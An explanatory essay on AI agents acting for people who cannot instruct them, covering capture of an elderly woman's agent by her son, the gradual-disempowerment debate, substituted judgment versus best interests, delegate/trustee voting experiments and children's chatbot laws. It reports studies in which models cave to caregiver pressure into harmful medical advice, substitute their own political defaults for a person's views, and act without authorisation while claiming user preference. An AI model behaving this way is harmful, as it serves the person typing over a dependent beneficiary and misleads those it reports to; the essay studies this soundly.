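# AI representation for children, future people and others who cannot direct an AI

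## Who cannot direct an AI, and why does that matter?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone with little supervision, planning the steps and using other software to carry them out. Agents write programs, book travel, answer letters and negotiate prices. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as delegates rather than tools, since a user can hand over a whole task.

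Infants, people with advanced dementia, animals, ecosystems and people not yet born cannot tell an AI what to do. An AI can still act for them, but someone else has to set it up and decide what it should do. An AI advocate is an AI system that acts or speaks for a being that cannot instruct it. AI advocates could range from a program that runs a sick person's household to one that argues before a legislature for people of the next century.

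### Four roles

When a woman tells an agent to renew her car insurance, she fills four roles at once. She is the principal, whose instructions the agent follows; the beneficiary, whose interests it should serve; the payer; and the appointer, who chose the agent and can dismiss it. If it buys her a bad policy, she suffers the consequences and has the power to dismiss it.

Suppose she now develops dementia, and her son subscribes to an agent that runs her household. It orders the shopping, pays the bills, reminds her to take her tablets, books carers and sends him a weekly report. Agents already do much of this. PYMNTS's *AI Is Stepping Up to Care for the Elderly* (2026) lists medication reminders, care coordination and messages to the family among their jobs. About one in four American adults looks after a loved one, and many of them are turning to AI (Spruill, 2026, *AI is reshaping caregiving.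 Some see companionship, others warning signs*).

The son chose the agent, pays for it and instructs it as its principal, while his mother is only the beneficiary. On most days this makes no difference, because he wants what is good for her. But she likes the heating on all night, and he worries about the bills. She keeps asking for a taxi to visit a friend he dislikes. Any money the agent does not spend on her care may one day be his. The agent's instructions about her life come from him, and she cannot change them or cancel the subscription.

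The roles can be split among more people. A court might appoint a guardian (called a "conservator" in some places) to decide for someone without legal capacity. The guardian might then pick the agent, with the mother's savings paying for it and a daughter giving the daily instructions. Or a pharmacy chain might supply the agent free, which makes it a payer with an interest in what the mother takes. Capture happens when an advocate comes to serve the interests of someone other than its beneficiary. It can happen without hacking or malice. Human guardians have done far worse, but a son who moves the settings a little towards cheaper carers each month has still gradually captured his mother's agent.

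The law has long treated people who hold power over another's affairs as fiduciaries, meaning they must put that person's interests before their own. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that in American agency law, an agent is a fiduciary who acts for a principal and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. The agent therefore owes this duty to the person giving the orders, whereas a guardian owes it to the person under guardianship, who gives no orders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Software owes neither an agent's duty nor a guardian's, so any legal duty to the mother rests on the humans around her.

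### Intent alignment concerns the principal

Much technical research on AI safety aims at what Christiano has called "intent alignment", for instance in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Christiano (2018) described this property earlier in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calling an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

The definition is about A's motives. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Knowing H better would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano also separated the alignment problem from the question of what is right to do. The aim is an AI that tries to do right by H, though it may fail.

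If H is the son, his agent will try to do what he wants, whether that is keeping his mother warm and content or lowering the bills. The definition includes no third person, so an agent can neglect the mother and still be perfectly intent-aligned. Better alignment research would not help her, because it would make the agent follow her son more closely.

The obvious fix is to treat the mother as H, but this moves the difficulty to the words "what H wants", which Christiano already considered more troublesome than the word "trying". Christiano's H can at least answer questions, and on this account an aligned assistant asks when it is unsure and the matter is worth the interruption. The mother may give one answer in the morning and another at night, and neither may match what she said ten years ago. A baby cannot answer, and it is doubtful that a river wants anything. Christiano remarked in passing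 that if a very weak assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. The same problem arises when the assistant is highly capable but H is three weeks old.

### What an advocate would have to go on

The groups have little in common except that they cannot direct an AI. Their differences affect what evidence an advocate could use, and four tests identify most of those differences.

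| Group | Wishes now? | Competent wishes in the past? | Competent wishes later? | Able to complain, ever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | Needs and likings, no views on decisions | No | Usually | Years later |
| Older children | Yes | On some matters | Usually | Yes, if adults listen |
| People with lifelong impairments | Yes, sometimes without words | Varies by person and decision | Varies, often with support | Many can, some only through others |
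| People losing capacity | Yes, perhaps at odds with earlier ones | Yes | Seldom, apart from good days | Early on, then less and less |
| Animals | Many species, yes | No | No | They can resist or show distress |
| Ecosystems | No | No | No | No |
| Future people | No | No | Yes, once they exist | Only after the decision |

The rows are broad categories. "Lifelong impairments" includes a man who lives in his own flat and needs help with money, and a woman who has never used a word. Capacity, in the legal sense, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so the same person may have the capacity to choose lunch but not to sell a house.

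Of these groups, only people losing capacity generally have a full adult record of what they wanted. An advocate can try to use that record to decide as the person would have decided, which lawyers call substituted judgment. A newborn has no such record, so the advocate has to rely on some view of what would be best for the child. But children have a protection that people losing capacity often lack, because they usually grow up and can question what was done for them. A woman of twenty can ask what happened to her savings. People born in 2150 will be able to ask similar questions about their climate, but everyone who made the decisions will be dead.

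An animal's protest is real but limited evidence. For example, a dog's refusal to enter a kennel is evidence about the kennel, but not about the charity that chose it. Ecosystems fail every test of the ability to direct an AI, and people dispute whether a forest has any interests beyond those of the creatures living in it.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these beings depended on other people long before anyone built an AI, but they may come to lose more by having no AI of their own. Sharp and colleagues warn that if governments design public services around agents, citizens without one risk falling behind. They distinguish between having an agent available and being able to use it, and list cost, digital literacy, language and usability among the obstacles. Subsidies and better design can reduce these obstacles for most adults. The mother's difficulty is different because someone else uses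 whatever agent she has access to.

A larger worry is that people in general could lose influence over their own societies. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argued that this could happen without an AI revolt, simply because machines become the more competitive choice for work, decisions, culture and even companionship. Institutions now look after people partly because they need them. Duvenaud said in an online discussion that bureaucracies and corporations have had to keep some humans "happy and healthy enough to actually run them", which has given those humans some bargaining power. They would lose that power if institutions no longer needed them.

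Newborns cannot strike, vote or sue. They have done tolerably well in many places because people who can do those things care about them. So if ordinary adults lose influence, their dependants lose the indirect influence they had through them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), dependence on AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment. Disempowerment begins when people can no longer challenge decisions or revise the arrangements, and it becomes permanent when they have no realistic way to recover that ability. Most of the beings in the table cannot challenge anything themselves, so they depend on others keeping the ability to do it for them.

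*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, as one remedy, building AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people's interests and can keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, gave the idea more weight than the paper had. Greenblatt argued that most of the problem would go away if every human had a competitive, aligned AI representative early enough, because people could then invest their wealth as shrewdly as anyone else and would learn in time if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy.

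Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that such representatives would help only marginally. States and corporations also pursue goals and will presumably have their own AIs, which will probably be stronger because these institutions can spend more on computation. A person who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but a clever plaintiff can outwit them because they are human too. Kulveit would expect a cheap personal model to lose to an expensive corporate one. Even equally capable models would not restore the balance, because a corporation's AIs can share information and work to one plan. Millions of personal AIs, each loyal to a different user, face a collective action problem in which everyone would gain from acting together but each has reasons not to. Kulveit concluded that people also need something like a state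 that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens.

Kulveit admitted that nobody had a good theory of how unequal AIs bargain, and that a lack of funding had nearly ended his group's experiments on it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) has since provided some evidence. The company, which makes the Claude models, had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of four parallel markets, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. People with Opus also closed about two more deals each. Yet participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is even-handed.

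This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, so it is weak evidence about lawsuits or legislation. Still, the result on price supports Kulveit, and the result on fairness should worry anyone designing an advocate for people who cannot speak for themselves. The participants were competent adults looking at their own bargains, yet those who got worse deals did not notice. The agents had also interviewed them beforehand about what to buy and sell and at what price, which no one can do with an infant. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites further early signs that weaker agents lose negotiations. It mentions two remedies that others have proposed, a guaranteed baseline service and credentials that let agents deal only with agents of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely.

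Some commenters under Kulveit's essay defended the idea of representatives. One proposed a government-run system in which each citizen would get an equally powerful AI, adjustable to that citizen's values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules, as in a giant parliament, and private competitors would be banned. A second commenter thought that representatives with shared values would coordinate far better than human negotiators do, and argued that dependence might turn out well anyway if companies' and states' AIs cared about humans, much as pets do well with their owners. A third was more pessimistic, arguing that even if all advisers were equally intelligent, those of the rich would have more capital and so gain an advantage.

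*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the paper's premise. It argues that if the technical problem of alignment is solved, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, since somebody will still own the capital and hold the offices. Its author guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This offers little reassurance for dependants, who will not be among the few people holding power.

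Defending the paper, Duvenaud granted that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that it did not directly address. For Duvenaud, the open empirical question is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. To illustrate the worry, Duvenaud imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who plead for them earnestly and see what is coming. But the representatives cannot create wealth as fast as humans who work for themselves, and eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell the forest.

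The monkeys in Duvenaud's story are meant to stand for humans. Read literally, the story describes an animal that loses even though it has a loyal, competent advocate, and it is the only contribution to the exchange in which the one represented never gives an instruction. The other contributions assume that people can direct their AIs. Greenblatt's representatives pursue people's interests "based on their direction". In the commenter's parliament, citizens adjust AIs to their own values, which a two-year-old citizen cannot do. If parents adjust the child's AI, a couple with four children controls six seats, and if the state does it, the state gains a delegate for every child in the country. Animals and future people have no seats at all. The comparison with pets does not help them much either, because a pig depends on humans as completely as a dog does, and their lives differ because of how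 the humans in charge happen to feel about them.

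## By what standard should an AI act for someone who cannot instruct it?

Courts, doctors and families have long had to decide for people who could not decide for themselves, and the law offers them two main standards. Substituted judgment means trying to decide as the person would have, while best interests means choosing what would be best for the person overall. An AI advocate could use either. It could also follow whatever wishes its beneficiary expresses now, or act as a steward, looking after something that has no wishes according to a purpose someone has set.

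These standards can give different answers about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient who identifies deeply with her intellect and, expecting Alzheimer's disease, decides she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music. Suppose she put her decision in writing and now catches pneumonia, which a week in hospital would probably cure. She says she won't go to hospital, then asks when she can plant the beans. The AI agent that runs her household has to advise her family whether to call an ambulance or keep her comfortable at home, where she will probably die.

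### Expressed wishes

An advocate can follow a being's wishes only if the being can show them now, through words, gestures or choices. Ecosystems and future people cannot do this, and newborns show little beyond hunger and discomfort.

American lawyers already work roughly to this standard. *Representing Clients with Diminished Capacity* quotes the American Bar Association's model rule, under which a lawyer keeps a normal relationship with a child or an impaired client "as far as reasonably possible". The lawyer may take protective action if the client is at risk of substantial harm and cannot act in their own interest.

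People's choices may be better evidence of their preferences than their words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave one AI agent a record of 13 choices a person had made between risky options, and gave another the person's written instructions. About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter through their instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. This result is mildly encouraging for beings who can choose but cannot write, although these participants could do both.

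The woman with pneumonia wants to avoid hospital and to plant beans, and she probably cannot have both. A careful advocate would notice that her wishes do not settle the matter. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to notice when a person's preferences leave a choice unsettled. An agent built on such a model may do something its user never authorised and present it as the user's preference.

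A more basic objection is that someone else may have produced the wish. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that AI systems can shape the preferences they then satisfy, which may not benefit the person. An agent that talks with the woman all day could persuade her to prefer the cheaper carer.

Defenders of expressed wishes can answer that few adults would keep control of their lives if others could overrule every bad choice. Pump Court Chambers' *Capacity to Litigate* (2022) explains that under English law, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide, and others must take all practicable steps to help them decide before treating them as unable to. This is a good answer when the person is merely being foolish, but it is weaker for a woman who cannot keep both the hospital and its purpose in mind at once, and it does not protect against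 manufactured wishes.

### Substituted judgment

Substituted judgment needs a record of what the person valued and chose, which mostly limits it to people who have lost capacity. The best evidence is an advance directive, in which someone leaves instructions for a time when they lack capacity. Letters, habits and friends' memories can also help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the orthodox legal approach, which gives a surrogate, meaning whoever decides for the patient, three steps to follow in order. The surrogate should honour the patient's directive if there is one. Otherwise, the surrogate should use the patient's past values to work out what they would have decided, and turn to best interests only when there isn't enough evidence to do that. Under this approach, the woman stays at home.

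*Substituted judgment, procreative beneficence, and the Ashley treatment* (2015) notes that critics doubt surrogates can reliably predict what a patient would have chosen. When there is little evidence, the standard can also make other people's decisions look like the patient's own. The Massachusetts case *Matter of McKnight* describes a settlement, approved by a judge in 1987, that provided for authorising "aversive procedures" on a private provider's clients "by way of substituted judgment". These procedures discourage behaviour by making it unpleasant. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a disabled client would have chosen them.

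One reply is that prediction can improve, perhaps with statistical preference predictors that estimate what a patient would choose. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) objects to the preoccupation with accuracy. It compares much of the research to the *Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that such studies miss how surrogates decide.

Even with a perfect prediction, the family of the woman with pneumonia would learn only what she wanted when her concerns were different. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier values remain hers even when she no longer understands them, just as one can preserve a dead sailor's boat for his sake. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska answered that a patient who still values things, such as her family ties, keeps her authority over how others treat her. If the woman's attachment to her garden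 counts as valuing, Jaworska's view supports calling the ambulance.

### Best interests

The best-interests standard can apply to any being whose life can go well or badly, including infants, animals and people who have never had capacity. The advocate needs to know what helps and harms beings of that kind, plus whatever it can learn about this one. For patients, the interests usually listed include comfort, freedom from pain and the development or recovery of abilities. This standard favours treatment for the woman, because a miserable week in hospital could give her several more summers in the garden.

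Whoever decides for someone else risks letting their own idea of a good life influence the decision. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions, and leaves the question open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that best interests need not be generic. A child who cannot weigh up two treatments may still love painting, which is a reason to prefer the treatment that lets her keep painting. Her advocate would then use much the same evidence as one applying substituted judgment, but could overrule an attachment that threatened to destroy everything else she cared about. This reply helps little with a newborn, who has no such attachments yet.

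### Stewardship

A steward needs facts about the thing in its care and a stated purpose for that care. For a river, these might be measurements of its flow and fish, and a law requiring that it stay clean enough to swim in. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, found a similar idea in the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who treated interests as "unattached" to particular people. Burke thought there was an agricultural interest distinct from what farmers wanted. He also thought Bristol's members of Parliament could represent Birmingham, which elected none, because both cities depended on trade.

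Stewardship suits ecosystems and is one way to treat future people. Könczöl (2013) objects in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* that future people are hard to represent because people who do not exist cannot hold actual rights or interests. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn add in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?* that we can take future people's interests into account only if we know what those interests will be.

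Some interests of future people are easy to foresee, since people in 2150 will need drinkable water whatever their tastes. A language model playing a citizen of 2150 would have to guess at the rest. Könczöl proposes building institutions on the fact that people alive today care about future generations. The steward's authority would then come from living people, but it could weaken when caring requires sacrifice.

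Stewardship is a poor standard for the woman with pneumonia. A steward told to keep her alive would recommend the ambulance, but one told to preserve her estate might not. In her case, the choice of standard largely determines the outcome.

### Models follow the person who is typing

Current models do not reliably apply any of these standards to the beneficiary. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing a doctor or vet in 450 simulated cases. The person asking was a parent, a pet owner or an older patient's adult child, and in some conversations kept pressing for a worse treatment. Among the cases it had first answered well, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice within five turns in 70% when the caregiver pressed for a worse treatment, compared with 19% when the caregiver did not. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate under pressure,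 at 33%, compared with 4% without it.

In a subset of cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues compared a patient who asked for the worse treatment with an adult child who asked for it on the patient's behalf. Pressure raised the failure rate by about 35 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33 when it came from the adult child, a difference well within the margin of error. When the adult child was pressing, few answers included a question about what the patient wanted or a suggestion to find out. The share was 12.6% among the first bad answers and 17.5% among the final answers where the advice had stayed sound.

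An AI model judged the answers and found a larger effect than two medical trainees did, so the true figures may be lower. Telling the models to put the patient first helped only partly: in children's cases, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from 40% to 32%.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over whether representatives should follow people's wishes or judge what is good for them. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the expressed preferences of constituents, while a trustee follows their own understanding of the best course. (A trustee in law is something else, the holder of property for a beneficiary or purpose.)

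Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the classic defence of the trustee style. He told the voters that their wishes should have great weight with him, but that he also owed them his judgment. A representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He thought binding instructions made no sense because voters would be deciding before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who heard the arguments.

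Unlike Burke's voters in Bristol, an infant or a forest cannot force out an AI that represents it. According to an editor's introduction to Burke's speech, by 1780 he had annoyed the voters so much that he could not win, and he withdrew and took a safe seat elsewhere.

Pitkin wanted to keep both styles despite the tension between them. Representatives should be free to act on their understanding of people's interests, and the people should be free to judge representatives by their own preferences. A representative who goes against those preferences should give reasons. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests. A trustee-style AI would need to know how to do this.

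An AI cannot act purely as a delegate for a person or thing that has no wishes to repeat. An AI "delegate" for a newborn repeats the parents' wishes, and one for a river repeats those of whoever wrote the AI's instructions. Someone has judged what is good for the baby or the river, and that judgment may come partly from the model, even if the delegate looks like a neutral messenger.

### What happens when a model acts as trustee

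Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much a model itself influences the votes it casts on a person's behalf. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on policies for each person. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

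As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare in the short and long term, both if the policy passed and if it failed. A formula with an adjustable weight then turned these scores into a vote. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in the prompt, and called the answer the model's default.

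When the weight strongly favoured the long term, all four models moved towards their own defaults on contested policies:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On average across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, which experts would welcome. But the models' defaults almost always matched expert opinion on the consensus topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trustee reasons from the evidence or drifts towards its own default.

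The shift was larger for Republican profiles, whose agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while agreement among Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. One imaginary Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension far higher than no pension, citing her health and finances but not her belief in self-reliance.

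Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether the predictions were right or whether the trustee had served them well. The smaller models were also erratic. As trustee, GPT-4o mini cast 97% of its votes for banning genetically modified food under one wording and 100% for allowing it under another.

Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on the newer ones. Related work suggests the problem persists. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested delegate-style prediction on real American voters from three presidential elections, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly but missed some groups' vote shares by 10 percentage points or more. Asking repeatedly did not help, because repetition does not correct a consistent error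 about a group. An AI acting as a delegate therefore still brings in its own assumptions.

Newer models still have defaults. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote in 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result 98% of the time, while Grok matched it 60% of the time, largely because it voted yes only three times. On a separate political questionnaire, leading models agreed with one another more than politicians of the same party did.

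People may not notice when an agent's views replace their own. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants who had helped personalise an agent endorsed its views as theirs even where the two clearly differed.

### Who sets the weight?

Fulay and colleagues used two formulas to combine the scores. The simpler one has a short-term score and a long-term score for each option:

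$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

The other divides the next thirty years into six five-year periods, numbered 0 to 5, and discounts the later ones:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

In both formulas, α lies between 0 and 1, and the trustee votes yes if "yes" has the higher total. A high α favours the short term in the simpler formula but the long term in the discounting formula. In the discounting formula, an α near 1 gives all six periods almost equal weight, while an α near 0 gives almost no weight to anything after the first five years.

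Suppose the woman with dementia recovers from her pneumonia, and her agent uses the simpler formula to decide whether to recommend a cataract operation. The operation would frighten and confuse her, but afterwards she could see her garden properly. "Yes" scores 30 now and 80 later, and "no" scores 60 now and 50 later. The totals are:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = 30\alpha + 80(1-\alpha) = 80 - 50\alpha$$

$$U_{\text{no}} = 60\alpha + 50(1-\alpha) = 50 + 10\alpha$$

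At α = 0.5, "yes" and "no" both score 55. At 0.4, "yes" wins by 60 to 54, and at 0.6, "no" wins by 56 to 50. The experiment itself included Maria, an imaginary Republican who cares for her elderly parents, and her vote also flips at 0.5. Claude's scores for her were 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term with universal healthcare, and 75 and 50 without it.

The woman and her eyes are the same whether α is 0.4 or 0.6, so whoever sets α helps decide whether she has the operation. The choice of model to produce the scores also affects the decision. A competent user could choose α and change it after a bad result, but the woman's α might be set by her son, who dreads the week of confusion, or by an insurer that would rather not pay for surgery. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users about any move towards the trustee style, but the user here is her son, so the disclosure would go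 to him and not to her.

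## Should a child's AI agent obey the parents or the child?

Most children have at least one adult with the legal right to decide for them, and that adult will usually choose, pay for and instruct the child's AI agent. This right shrinks as the child grows up. In England, for example, a sixteen-year-old can consent to surgery without a parent's consent. An agent that serves the same child for ten years would therefore have to obey the child, rather than the parents, on more decisions over time.

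### What children's rights law requires

The main international text is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions by courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions. Article 5 obliges governments to respect parents' right to guide a child, so long as the guidance fits the child's "evolving capacities". This means that a child's say should grow with the child's understanding. Article 12 entitles any child who can form a view to express it on all matters that affect them, and requires adults to give it weight according to the child's age and maturity.

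None of this obliges anyone to obey a child. A parent who listens carefully and then says no has respected Article 12. But Article 5 describes parents as guiding a child in the use of the child's own rights, so it gives little support to a parent who tells an agent to keep all outside news from a fourteen-year-old.

The treaty binds governments, not software companies. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors it published General Comment 25, its guidance on applying the treaty to digital technology. The committee said parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. It warned that tracking tools can stop a child from contacting a helpline, and recommended that children be able to use online counselling without a parent's consent.

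English law has a more exact test. Victoria Gillick challenged government advice that doctors could sometimes prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. The test applies to each decision separately, so a girl of fourteen may be "Gillick competent" to agree to a filling but not to heart surgery. Judges have since been less willing to let competent minors refuse treatment, and in the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held that a court could override such a refusal.

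The doctor in *Gillick* could question the girl face to face, but an agent has only what someone types or says to it, and that person may be someone else, such as her older sister. For serious decisions, the agent would do better to refer the child to a person who can judge her competence than to judge it alone.

### Where parents' authority comes from

Suppose a devout couple tell their daughter's agent to steer her away from university and towards the family's farm. Philosophers disagree about why parents have the right to make such decisions, and the agent would treat the instruction differently under each account.

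On one view, parents have authority only because children do better when someone who knows and loves them is in charge. The agent should then usually obey the parents, since they know far more about the girl than it does, but it need not follow an instruction that clearly works against her. This view is closest to Article 3, but it lets whoever defines her interests overrule the family, and an AI company could end up doing so through its model's defaults.

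Others hold that parents also have rights of their own, including a right to share their way of life with their children. An agent built on this account would follow the couple even if another plan were somewhat better for the girl. It would refuse only if that meant taking part in serious harm. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had not found out what the children wanted.

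In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the Amish cases and argued for a "right to an open future". He thought some adult rights, such as the right to choose an occupation, are held in trust for children until they grow up, and that parents can violate these rights in advance by closing off the options. On this account, the agent may teach the girl to farm, but must not let the deadline for her exams pass without mentioning it. Critics reply that nobody can keep every option open. To have any chance of becoming a concert violinist, a child has to start young, and the hours of practice rule out other things.

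Feinberg's argument matters more when a child has an AI agent, because parents enforce their own rules imperfectly. They get tired, and the child still encounters other ideas through teachers, cousins and library books. An agent that chooses a child's reading, answers her questions and fills her calendar can apply a parent's rule all day for years. This is a good reason to give parents more freedom to restrict what an agent does for a child than to direct what it tries to make her believe.

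### Who can read, restrict and override

OpenAI's ChatGPT has the best-documented parental controls. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported that the company introduced them in September 2025, a month after it was sued by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent who links accounts with a teenager can switch off voice, image generation, memory and the browser that lets ChatGPT act on websites, and can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The teenager can see these settings but not change them.

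The parent cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's reviewers assess signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating, and may send the parent a short description of the concern without a transcript. OpenAI also tells the parent if it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. According to Bitdefender, OpenAI may contact the police if nobody can reach the parents of a teenager in danger. Bitdefender also reports critics' complaint that the teenagers most at risk may refuse to link accounts. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

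Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had a separate version for users aged 13 to 17. According to Notebookcheck, people who give an age in that range at sign-up are placed in it automatically, and a model looks for other users in that range, using signals such as the topics they discuss and when they are active. OpenAI says in *Building towards age prediction* that it will treat doubtful cases as under 18. Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside firm. Such a system estimates a user's age but does not assess whether she understands the decision in front of her, which is the test in *Gillick*.

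Other companies have set different age rules. Character.AI, which hosts companion characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025. Google announced that year that it would open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through accounts their parents manage.

American states have moved faster than Congress on chatbot safety. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills by August and favoured parental controls over bans. California and New York have since passed quite different laws.

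California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after the boy in the lawsuit, on September 10, 2026. Its main requirements take effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must by default turn off a companion chatbot's long-term memory and notifications for minors, and limit minors' use to one hour at a sitting and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, and a parent can block a child under 16 from using the chatbot at all. A teenager whose parents never link an account keeps the strictest settings until 18, which is hard on those whose parents are absent or indifferent.

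The final text of California's chatbot law requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm to either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described this as a requirement to alert parents. An earlier draft was stricter and, according to the California Legislature's analysis, required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours.

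New York's law, signed on October 28 and effective from January 1, 2027, bans certain chatbot features for minors even if their parents consent. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve, including flattery, claims to have emotions and encouragement to keep the chats secret. Its definition covers almost any general-purpose chatbot. The law also bans any suggestion that the chatbot has a professional relationship with the child, and any use of personal matters the child mentioned in an earlier session. Read literally, these clauses would stop an AI advocate from telling a girl that it represents her, or from using what she told it last week about her stepfather. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several of the categories were broadly worded or undefined.

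| | ChatGPT, linked teen account | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the chats? | Company reviewers in some cases, not parents | Parents can request a child's data as far as state privacy law allows | The new law gives parents no access |
| Who can restrict use? | The linked parent | The state sets defaults, which only a parent can relax | The state |
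| Who can override whom? | The teenager can unlink | A parent can block a child under 16 | Neither parent nor child can lift the bans |
| Who hears of a crisis? | The linked parent, in limited cases | A linked parent or a helpline | An earlier law requires referral to a crisis center |

Federal law is unsettled. The House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four competing proposals, some covering chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another pending bill, the CHATBOT Act, would require parental controls for teenagers nationwide. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that the bill imposes a single answer on families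 who disagree about when teenagers should use AI.

These rules cover chatbots that talk to children, but they don't settle what an agent should do when it acts for a child over many years and the people around her disagree. Suppose Nadia's parents give her such an agent when she is six. It reads with her, keeps her calendar, orders what she needs and writes to her school.

### A secret

When Nadia is six, she tells the agent that she has been hiding her peas in a plant pot, and asks it not to tell. The agent does not have to report this. But it should not promise to keep secrets in general, because she cannot yet tell which ones are dangerous, and adults who abuse children often teach them to keep quiet. This approach fits the laws in New York and California. New York's bans encouraging secrecy and California's bans coaching a child to conceal her use of the chatbot, but neither requires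 a chatbot to report everything a child says.

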